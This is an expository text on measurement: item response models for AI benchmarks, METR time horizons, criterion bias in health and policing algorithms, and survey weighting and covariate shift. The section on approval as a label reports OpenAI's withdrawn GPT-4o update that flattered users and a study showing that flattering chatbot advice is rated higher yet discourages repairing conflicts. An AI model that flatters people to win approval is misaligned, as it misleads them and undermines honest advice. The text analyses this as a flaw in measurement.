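Once the items' difficulties are on one scale, we can compare people who answered different items. Suppose Ann correctly answers seven of ten items with b = −1, and Ben correctly answers four of ten with b = 1, all with a = 1. Ann's estimated ability is −1 + ln(7/3), or about −0.15. Ben's is 1 + ln(4/6), or about 0.6, so he seems more able despite his lower score. Ten items are too few to be sure, because each estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.7. The comparison also needs a link between the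 two sets of items, such as a group of people who answered both.

The curves also show which items are worth asking. An item adds a² × P × (1 − P) to the precision of an ability estimate, where P is the chance of a correct answer. For someone with an ability of 1, the hard item in the table adds 1.0 and the easy one about 0.1, but for someone with an ability of −1, the easy item adds more than three times as much as the hard one. After every answer, an adaptive test re-estimates the person's ability and uses this formula to select the most informative remaining item. It stops when the standard error is small enough. By the 1990s, American graduate-school and military entrance exams had computer versions that worked this way.

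### Shorter benchmarks

AI developers have a similar reason to use fewer questions, since running a large model on thousands of them is expensive. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues grouped MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions by how earlier models had answered them and picked 100 representatives. They then used an item response model to predict the answers to the rest. The estimated scores were typically within about two points of the full scores, while estimates from 100 random questions would typically be off by about four. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues chose questions adaptively, matching each one to the model's estimated ability. They got more stable scores on MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions.

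Both methods need answers from many earlier models to estimate the items' curves, but developers often publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes an archive called OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. But each of its datasets has answers from only 11 to 252 models, and psychometricians usually want several hundred test-takers to estimate a two-parameter curve. A short benchmark is also reliable only if the same questions are hard for new models as for old ones. A model with an unusual mix of skills could get a misleading score on 100 questions that gave accurate scores for earlier models.

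### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Developers seldom run all models on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark that separates one year's models may be too easy for the next year's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treated this like the problem of comparing people who took different tests. It applied the two-parameter curve to entire benchmarks, so that a model's expected score depends on the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks provided the links needed to compare the rest.

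The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, although the statistical model does not use dates.

Averages carry less information than individual answers. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them yet. A single number also can't describe a model that is unusually good or bad at particular tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was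 taken.

The research group Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the evaluation organization METR used it to assess progress at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This ratio treats a unit at the top of the scale as equal to one at the bottom, but they are equal only because of the assumed shape of the curve. Stretching the upper part of the scale and bending the curves to match would fit the same scores and give a different speed-up. Noise can also be mistaken for acceleration. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it reported one 38% of the time on average.

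### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's own measure, the time horizon, gets its units from outside the AI results. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each system:

log odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time).

This is the two-parameter formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success. If a system has a one-hour horizon and β is 0.6, its chance of success is about 77% on a 15-minute task and 23% on a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only 12 minutes.

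*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) estimated that leading models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026), concluded that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

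Time horizons mean little unless tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on METR's earlier set of 228 tasks, using results from 26 systems. They estimated the relationship from the data instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A system therefore needs far less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their model predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimated difficulty from models' answers across several benchmarks, found that the relationship was a straight line. The two results conflict mainly over the short tasks, which matter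 little for current systems.

The human times are noisy measurements, and many of those for the longest tasks are only estimates. In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had measured times for 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error varied with task length, for example because METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and the published data can't rule this out.

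A horizon also applies only to a particular kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while company work is messier. Both sets of figures could therefore be right for their own tasks, but it is a mistake to use one to forecast the other.

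### Model size and the general factor

Psychometric methods were developed for large samples of separate people. Many language models belong to families of small modifications of the same original, so a thousand models may provide much less evidence than a thousand people. The sample is also selected, because companies mostly release models that did well in private tests. A question that leaked into one family's training data will be easier for that family than for equally able models from other families, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. Models also differ enormously in size, which affects almost every score.

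Studies have found a large general factor in language models' scores. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reduced 3,862 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard to 591 less redundant ones and found a factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, which they named "Artificial General Ability". In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns suspected that such factors mostly reflected model size. Kearns analyzed 4,395 models from a later version of the leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on which early language models had done worse than people. An ordinary factor analysis again produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The logarithm of a model's parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

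Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which gives size its own place:

- capability = w × log(number of parameters) + a remainder
- transformed task score = loadings × capabilities + error.

In this statistical model, an AI model's size raises its capabilities, as in the scaling laws that developers use to predict performance. Those capabilities raise its test scores, as in factor analysis, and each task has its own error term. The transformation adjusts for guessing and makes the S-shaped relation between capability and score linear. With five capabilities included, the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated any longer.

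Kearns concludes that the factor was an illusion produced by size, but the thesis's own comparisons don't quite support this. A model with the transformed scores and no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation had therefore broken up the factor, probably because a straight-line model needs extra or distorted factors to approximate a curve. Size also doesn't explain most of what the tasks have in common, since their average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns adjusted for it. Parameter count is only a rough measure of scale, and some of the remaining correlation may arise because models of equal size can differ greatly in how much data they learned from.

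Kearns also tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on tasks that weren't used to estimate them. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task to learn how its scores depended on those capabilities, and then predicted the top 20%. The comparison method used principal components instead of capabilities. These are weighted sums of scores chosen to capture as much variance as possible, without allowing for error in each task.

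| Prediction from | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of its total advantage came from a single task about ordering events in time. Kearns's comparison better supports the more modest claim that either summary of a model's other scores predicts much better than the model's size does.

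### Summaries and causes

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether a general factor is a real thing in the head. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could produce Spearman's pattern without any general ability. Suppose the mind has a great many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If test i uses a share pᵢ of the elements, the correlation between two tests will on average be

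√pᵢ × √pⱼ.

This has the same form as λᵢ × λⱼ. Tests that use 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the elements would produce exactly the table of correlations at the start of this section, so no statistical analysis of that table could distinguish Thomson's theory from Spearman's.

Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, compares ability tests with body measurements. Nineteen measurements of US Air Force personnel have a factor structure much like that of 16 ability questions, with a general factor of "bigness" at the top. Bigness summarizes traits such as long arms and broad chests but doesn't cause them. Revelle calls factors "convenient fictions" and thinks psychologists have put too much effort into measuring them purely and too little into prediction.

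The two aims can conflict. If k items each correlate r with an outcome and c with each other, their total correlates with the outcome at

k × r / √(k + k(k − 1)c).

If ten items each correlate 0.3 with an outcome, their total correlates 0.40 with it when the items correlate 0.5 with each other, but 0.69 when they correlate only 0.1. Strongly correlated items make a purer measure of one thing, but they repeat the same information. In one of Revelle's examples, five questions about traditionally feminine activities correlated 0.56 with gender, and five about masculine activities correlated 0.52. All ten together correlated 0.74, even though a single factor explained only 15% of the variance in their total. Someone building an AI index to forecast useful work might also do better with benchmarks that correlate weakly with each other.

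A summary score can still be useful for estimating how a new model will do on a test it hasn't taken, whether or not language models have a general ability. Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data.

Whether the factor causes the scores matters once developers train particular skills. If a general ability produced the scores, training that improved coding by raising this ability should improve everything else. If the factor only summarizes separate skills that have so far improved together, developers could improve one without improving the others. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that in METR's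 update, models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

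## What if the recorded outcome is not the outcome that matters?

The hiring firm judges its test by comparing scores with supervisors' ratings a year later. If the two agree, the firm concludes that the test finds good workers, but this assumes that a high rating means good work. Random error in the ratings would only weaken the correlation, but ratings may also consistently reflect something other than the quality of the work. Personnel psychologists of the 1940s and 1950s called this the criterion problem, and machine-learning developers face it whenever they choose a label.

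### Tests that predicted training but not combat

Psychologists knew early that ratings were weak evidence. In 1926 Walter Bingham and Max Freyd called them "the least dependable of criteria" in *Procedures in employment psychology*. According to the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991), ratings remained the most common criterion outside the military anyway, because they were cheap and employers found them plausible.

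During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces ran an experiment in which 1,311 applicants entered pilot training whatever their scores on the selection tests. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed to complete the course, compared with 24% in the highest. Captain John Jenkins and his colleagues in the Navy wanted to know whether such tests also identified good combat pilots. They asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want on their wing. The tests hardly predicted these nominations, and the Army's own studies of combat performance had similar results.

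Nominations are a noisy measure, and the men in combat had already passed selection, which narrows the range of scores and weakens any correlation. The tests may have predicted combat performance better than they appeared to. Flight school results couldn't show whether they did, because those results measured a different outcome.

In *Problems and Techniques*, the Army program's volume on research methods, Thorndike (1947) called the final goal of selection the ultimate criterion. For a bombardier, it might be dropping every bomb on the designated target in combat. Evidence about such a goal usually arrives late or not at all, so researchers use intermediate criteria, such as graduation from advanced training or an officer's rating. Even a rating from the combat zone is intermediate, because the Air Forces needed men who flew well, regardless of how their superiors rated them. People can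 choose an ultimate criterion only by argument, since there is no further standard to check it against.

Thorndike warned that a test can predict an intermediate criterion quite well and have no relation at all to the ultimate one. A vocabulary test might forecast grades in gunnery school and be useless for choosing combat gunners. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that, with every quantity in standard units,

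rating = 0.6 × quality of work + 0.6 × fluency + noise,

where fluency means ease of speaking and has no relation to quality of work. A perfect test of work quality would correlate 0.6 with the ratings. So would a perfect test of fluency, which would be useless for hiring. A model that received both scores would weight them equally and reach a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings, but its correlation with quality of work would be only 0.71, lower than that of the work-quality test alone. A larger sample would just confirm these figures.

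### Deficiency and contamination

Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor's 1950 paper *The theory and classification of criterion bias* classifies the ways a criterion can go wrong. A criterion is deficient if it leaves out part of what matters, as the firm's ratings do if supervisors never see employees helping each other. It is contaminated if it includes something that doesn't matter, as the ratings do if supervisors are more generous to people they like. Sales figures would have both faults, since they leave out careful service after the sale and include the luck of getting a rich territory.

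*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the professional society of industrial psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who learns an employee's test score before rating that person. This kind of contamination makes the test look more valid than it is. Brogden and Taylor also listed bad weighting of the parts of an overall score and unequal scale units, as when the step from "poor" to "fair" represents a larger difference in performance than the step from "good" to "excellent". Messick later described deficiency in tests as "construct underrepresentation" and contamination as "construct-irrelevant variance".

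### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case in machine learning comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and they use commercial software to find those patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them using a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software used one year's insurance claims, without race, to predict the next year's costs. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

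Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker, with 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%.

The groups differed because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Across the whole sample, they had 58% more chronic illnesses but cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that even equal spending did not mean equal need, because more of the money spent on Black patients went to emergency care. In Brogden and Taylor's terms, cost was a deficient measure of illness because it left out untreated conditions. It was also contaminated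 because it reflected how easily people could get care.

The researchers simulated how admissions to the program would change without the gap. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the disparity, but the simulation used race and health records directly, so a developer who only changes the label should expect a smaller increase.

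Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model put at highest risk. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
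| Number of chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a developer who compared the models by how well they predicted cost would have kept cost as the label.

More careful testing of the same kind would not have helped. A developer who has only scores and costs can check whether Black and White patients with the same score cost the same, which they nearly did, but not whether they are equally sick. If a second hospital had identical scores and costs, but its Black and White patients who cost the same were equally sick, every accuracy figure would match the first hospital's, on held-out patients as well as on the training set. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the gap in health only because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results.

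The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers combined predictions of health and cost in one index, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic illnesses isn't the ultimate criterion either. It omits undiagnosed conditions, so it probably still understates illness among people with poor access to care. Because the program is meant to help patients, the ideal label would be how much each one gains from joining. Hospitals assume that the sickest gain most, which may be wrong for some illnesses. But a hospital that only wanted to forecast its budget would have had no reason to replace cost as the label.

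### Arrests and patrols

Scores that American courts use to judge defendants have a similar weakness. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest records leave out crimes the police never solve, and they depend on where officers patrol and whom they stop.

Predictions can make such records worse. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program that sends police to likely crime locations, to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that people of different races used drugs at similar rates, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. To imitate what extra patrols would find, Lum and Isaac then added 20% more recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent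 officers. The algorithm predicted more and more crime in the places it had already chosen. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) compares this loop with hiring software, which is trained on a company's past choices and then influences the choices used to train later versions.

Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved why the loop occurs. Suppose police divide their patrols between districts A and B in proportion to past records. If p is the share of patrols that go to A, and λ is the chance that a patrol in a district finds a crime, then on average

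new records in A : new records in B = p × λ(A) : (1 − p) × λ(B).

If the districts have equal crime but A starts with 60% of the records, A will on average supply 60% of the new ones, so the error persists. If crime rates differ, the records eventually exaggerate the difference. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 50% of the time in A and 40% in B, so that A has 56% of the crime, and each district starts with 50 records. A's share of the records will be about 64% when there are 1,400 in total and 76% when there are 21,000, and it will keep rising toward 100%.

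Ensign and colleagues remove the loop by discarding a larger share of the incidents that patrols find in places they visit more often. Suppose police patrol A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. If the program keeps an incident from A with probability 1 − p and one from B with probability p, both sides of the ratio contain p × (1 − p), which cancels to leave λ(A) : λ(B). Like Horvitz and Thompson's survey estimates, the method relies on knowing the chance of observing each place. The police must keep track of that chance and give up some of their data. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but do not remove it.

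These results come from models and simulations, and drug crime is an extreme case because police discover most of it themselves. Burglary victims usually call the police, so a feedback loop based on burglaries should be weaker. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and two colleagues published a randomized trial from Los Angeles in 2018. They found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when the algorithm directed patrols and days when police analysts did. This is evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts over that period, but not that either sent patrols where the most crime was, since the analysts worked from police records too.

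### How wrong would the records have to be?

Nobody has a complete record of crimes, but researchers can work out how much error in the arrest data would reverse a finding. Suppose that, among defendants with the same risk score, police rearrest 60% of group A and 50% of group B within two years. The score then seems too harsh on group B, whose members reoffend less often than others with the same score. If wrongful arrests are rare enough to ignore,

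true reoffending rate = rearrest rate / share of reoffenders whom police catch.

The finding reverses if the share of reoffenders caught in group B is less than 83% (50/60) of the share caught in group A. For example, if police catch 80% of reoffenders in group A, it reverses when they catch fewer than 67% in group B.

Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Max G'Sell published a more general version of this sensitivity analysis in 2020. On two criminal-justice datasets, they found that even small biases in the recorded outcomes could cast doubt on a conclusion about fairness. Researchers also can't safely assume the direction of the bias. In 2021 Fogliato and other colleagues studied violent offenses in 16 US states and found that racial differences in the chance of arrest varied in size and direction with the circumstances of the crime.

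### Approval as a label for good answers

Developers of language models often use people's approval as the label. Someone picks the better of two answers or clicks a thumbs-up, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. The goal is a true and useful answer. Approval is a deficient measure of this because people often can't tell whether an answer is true, and it is contaminated because they enjoy being agreed with.

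In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, had weakened a reward signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model, though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show whether they like it because it flatters them.

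In two experiments in 2025, with 1,604 participants in all, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared people's approval of a chatbot's advice with its effect on their willingness to repair a conflict. Some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with the chatbot. Flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict, but participants rated those answers as better. A developer who used the ratings as labels would train the model to give flattering advice. Willingness to repair the conflict is itself only an intermediate criterion, since some participants may have been right.

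### Old remedies and their costs

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer and others, 2021) advises organizations to write down an algorithm's "ideal target" and compare it with the "actual target". These are new names for Thorndike's ultimate and intermediate criteria, and most of the remedies are old as well.

In *Procedures in employment psychology*, Bingham and Freyd advised anyone with several criteria to correlate the test with each one separately, because a test may predict one kind of success and not another. Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same when they compared models on both cost and illness. A second outcome is often easy to get if an organization already records it. But when outcomes conflict, someone has to decide how much each one counts, and *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991) treats that decision as a matter of economic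 judgment and social values. Extra outcomes also help little if they share a fault, as when one supervisor's general opinion of an employee influences every rating.

Thorndike suggested collecting the best possible record for a special group, then choosing for everyday use the intermediate criteria that agree with it. The hiring firm could watch some of its employees carry out a sample of real tasks and compare the results with their ratings. Gottfredson notes that such tests require equipment, examiners and lost working time. A small group also gives an imprecise estimate. If ratings correlate 0.5 with the task results of 50 employees, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.68. The agreement may not last either, because raters can behave differently once their ratings affect pay or promotion. Gottfredson cites evidence that scores on the same measure, collected once for research and once for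 appraisal, are sometimes uncorrelated. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to have experts check a random sample of answers, which is slower and more expensive than counting clicks.

Sensitivity analysis is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs no new data, and it goes furthest beyond what the wartime psychologists did. Thorndike expected researchers to judge a criterion's relevance mainly by reasoning about the job. Sensitivity analysis lets them express that judgment as a number that others can dispute, but it can't determine which number is right. In the rearrest example, someone who knows the local police still has to decide whether they could plausibly catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and fewer than 67% in the other.

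## When can weighting repair an unrepresentative sample?

A poll can record every answer correctly and still be wrong about the population if the people who answer differ from those who don't. In 1936 The Literary Digest, an American magazine, mailed about ten million mock ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. The Republican, Alf Landon, received 1,293,669 votes and President Franklin Roosevelt received 972,897. Roosevelt's share of the two-candidate vote was 42.9% in the poll and 62.5% in the election.

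Non-response caused more of the 1936 Literary Digest poll's error than the mailing list did. Textbooks usually blame the list, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations and so missed many poorer voters. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, used a Gallup poll from May 1937 that had asked people how they voted and whether they had received and returned a Digest ballot. Even among owners of cars or telephones, about 54% had voted for Roosevelt. If everyone on the list had replied, the Digest poll would have shown Roosevelt with 56.6%. The list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error, and non-response for the other 13.7. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

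It is uncertain how much of the error came from the list and how much from non-response. In 1988 Peverill Squire used the same Gallup poll to estimate, roughly, that the list caused 11 points of the error and non-response caused 7. Of the people who told Gallup they had received a ballot, 64% said they had returned it, but the real rate was 24%, so Lusinchi had to adjust for the difference. Both analyses imply that the poll would have predicted the right winner if everyone who received a ballot had returned it.

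The Literary Digest could have corrected some of the error in its 1936 poll, because its ballots also asked how people had voted in 1932. Of those who said they had voted, 50.7% reported voting Republican, but the Republicans had won only 39.7% of the vote. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, describe a correction by Sharon Lohr and Michael Brick that gives each ballot from a 1932 Republican voter a weight of 0.78 and each ballot from a 1932 Democratic voter a weight of 1.20. The corrected poll gives Roosevelt 276 of the 531 electoral votes, enough to win, but he won 523. The corrections that Chance and colleagues tried still left an average error of 13 or 14 points in a state's result, down from 18.6.

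### Known chances of selection

Weighting is most reliable when the researcher has set each person's chance of selection in advance. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued for this by criticizing a sample that the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had taken from the 1921 census. They had to choose about 15% of the original sheets to keep before the rest were destroyed. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts that together almost exactly matched the national averages of seven variables. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* reports that the sample still differed substantially from the country on other important variables.

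Gini and Galvani had considered random selection, but they calculated that a random sample of 29 districts would have only about an 8% chance of estimating average income to within 1.5% of the true value. Neyman thought they had chosen units that were too large. Italy also had 8,354 communes, and a random sample of more than a thousand of those would have been much more accurate.

Random selection also lets a researcher calculate a margin of error, even when the chances differ from person to person. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the general estimator, which according to *Sample survey theory and methods* Narain had also proposed in 1951. If person i gives the answer yᵢ and had a chance πᵢ of being in the sample,

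estimated population total = sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over everyone in the sample.

Weighting each respondent by 1 / πᵢ, where πᵢ is person i's probability of being in the sample, gives the correct population total on average. Person i adds yᵢ / πᵢ to the estimate with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so their average contribution is yᵢ. The weight 1 / πᵢ is the number of people respondent i represents.

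Suppose a company has 800 office workers and 200 warehouse workers, and asks 40 randomly chosen people from each group whether they want a new shift system.

| Group | Workers | Asked | Chance | Weight | In favor | Weighted total in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Warehouse | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Half of the 80 respondents are in favor, but the weighted total is 650 of 1,000 workers, or 65%.

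### Covariate shift

Machine-learning developers use the same weights for covariate shift, in which the inputs are distributed differently in training and in use while the relation of outcome to input stays the same. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that, for large samples and a model too simple to fit the true relation, the best weight for a training example with input x is

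weight(x) = density of x in use / density of x in training.

Office workers are 80% of the company and 50% of the sample, so their weight is 1.6. For warehouse workers it is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. The ratio is 4 to 1, the same as between 20 and 5. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, wrote the weight as

weight(x) = chance of selection overall / chance of selection given x,

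which is the Horvitz-Thompson weight multiplied by a constant. Shimodaira borrowed the idea openly, noting that survey statisticians already fitted models this way.

Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2006), used one of Shimodaira's examples to show why the weights matter. The true relation is the curve y = −x + x³, and the model is a straight line. The training inputs are centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the inputs the model will be used on are centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best line has a slope of 0.5 for the training inputs and −0.73 for the inputs the model will be used on. Weighting moves the fitted line toward the line with the negative slope. A model that included x³ could fit the whole curve, and Shimodaira proved that when the model is correct, equal weights are best in large samples.

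Survey designers know the selection chances because they set them, but developers usually have to estimate them. Cortes and colleagues proved that for many learning methods, the harm from wrong weights is at most proportional to their distance from the right ones. Huang and colleagues chose weights that made the average features of the training examples match those of unlabeled examples from the new setting, without estimating the densities. This resembles raking, the survey method that Lusinchi used on the Gallup data, which adjusts weights until the sample's totals match known population totals. Huang and colleagues' method beat unweighted training in all 23 experiments, but the researchers had created the selection bias themselves.

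### Two conditions and a cost

Weighting requires selection on observables, meaning that among people with the same recorded variables, selection is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the company emails everyone instead, and supporters are twice as likely to reply as opponents in both the office and the warehouse. If true support is 50% in each group, it will look like 67% in each, and reweighting the groups can't change that. The Digest's corrected poll probably had this fault. A 1932 Democrat who had turned against Roosevelt may have been keener to reply than one who had not, and weighting by the 1932 vote can't correct for that. Selection on unobservables requires other methods, such as Heckman's in economics. Cortes and colleagues note that machine-learning work, including Bianca Zadrozny's, commonly assumes that selection is on observables.

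Weighting also requires every kind of case to have some chance of selection. If a company surveys its staff by email and night-shift workers have no company email, their probability of selection, π, is zero and their weight, 1 / π, is undefined. The company can only assume that their views match those of some group it did survey.

Even when both conditions hold, weighting increases the variance of an estimate, because a few heavily weighted answers can dominate it. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a common measure of this cost:

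effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the company, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 17,000, so the 80 answers give about as much precision as 59 from a simple random sample. Larger differences reduce the effective sample size much more. If a group makes up 1% of 1,000 training examples but half of the cases in use, each of its ten members gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 40.

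Developers can accept some bias in return for less variance. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising each weight to a power λ, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. With λ = 0.5, the company would estimate support at 58% instead of 65%, but the effective sample size would rise to 72. According to *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), weighting for differences in inputs that don't matter to the outcome only adds error.

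### Networks that fit every example

Weights can have almost no effect on large neural networks after long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, counting mistakes on one class up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had largely disappeared.

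Weights affect how a straight line is fitted because the line usually can't match every training example, and the weights determine which errors count most. A large network can fit every example, and an error of zero stays zero whatever its weight. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved that for linear models with more parameters than examples, and for very wide networks, training with almost any weights produces nearly the same model as training without them. The paper also showed that a penalty on large parameter values restores some of the effect, but only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

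These results don't apply to a model that can't fit all its data, such as a language model trained on most of its text only once or a few times. Weights also keep their full effect on a test set, where a developer can use them to estimate accuracy in a new population.

### Image datasets that a computer can recognize

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros examined unrepresentative samples in computer vision. They trained a program to identify which of 12 well-known datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. They then trained car recognizers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. On average, the recognizers scored about half as well on the other datasets as on their own. Torralba and Efros also estimated that, for a test on the PASCAL dataset, a car example from the LabelMe dataset was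 about a quarter as useful for training as one from PASCAL.

Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, while ImageNet had many racing cars. Weighting can't turn side views into front views, so a developer who lacks front views needs new pictures.

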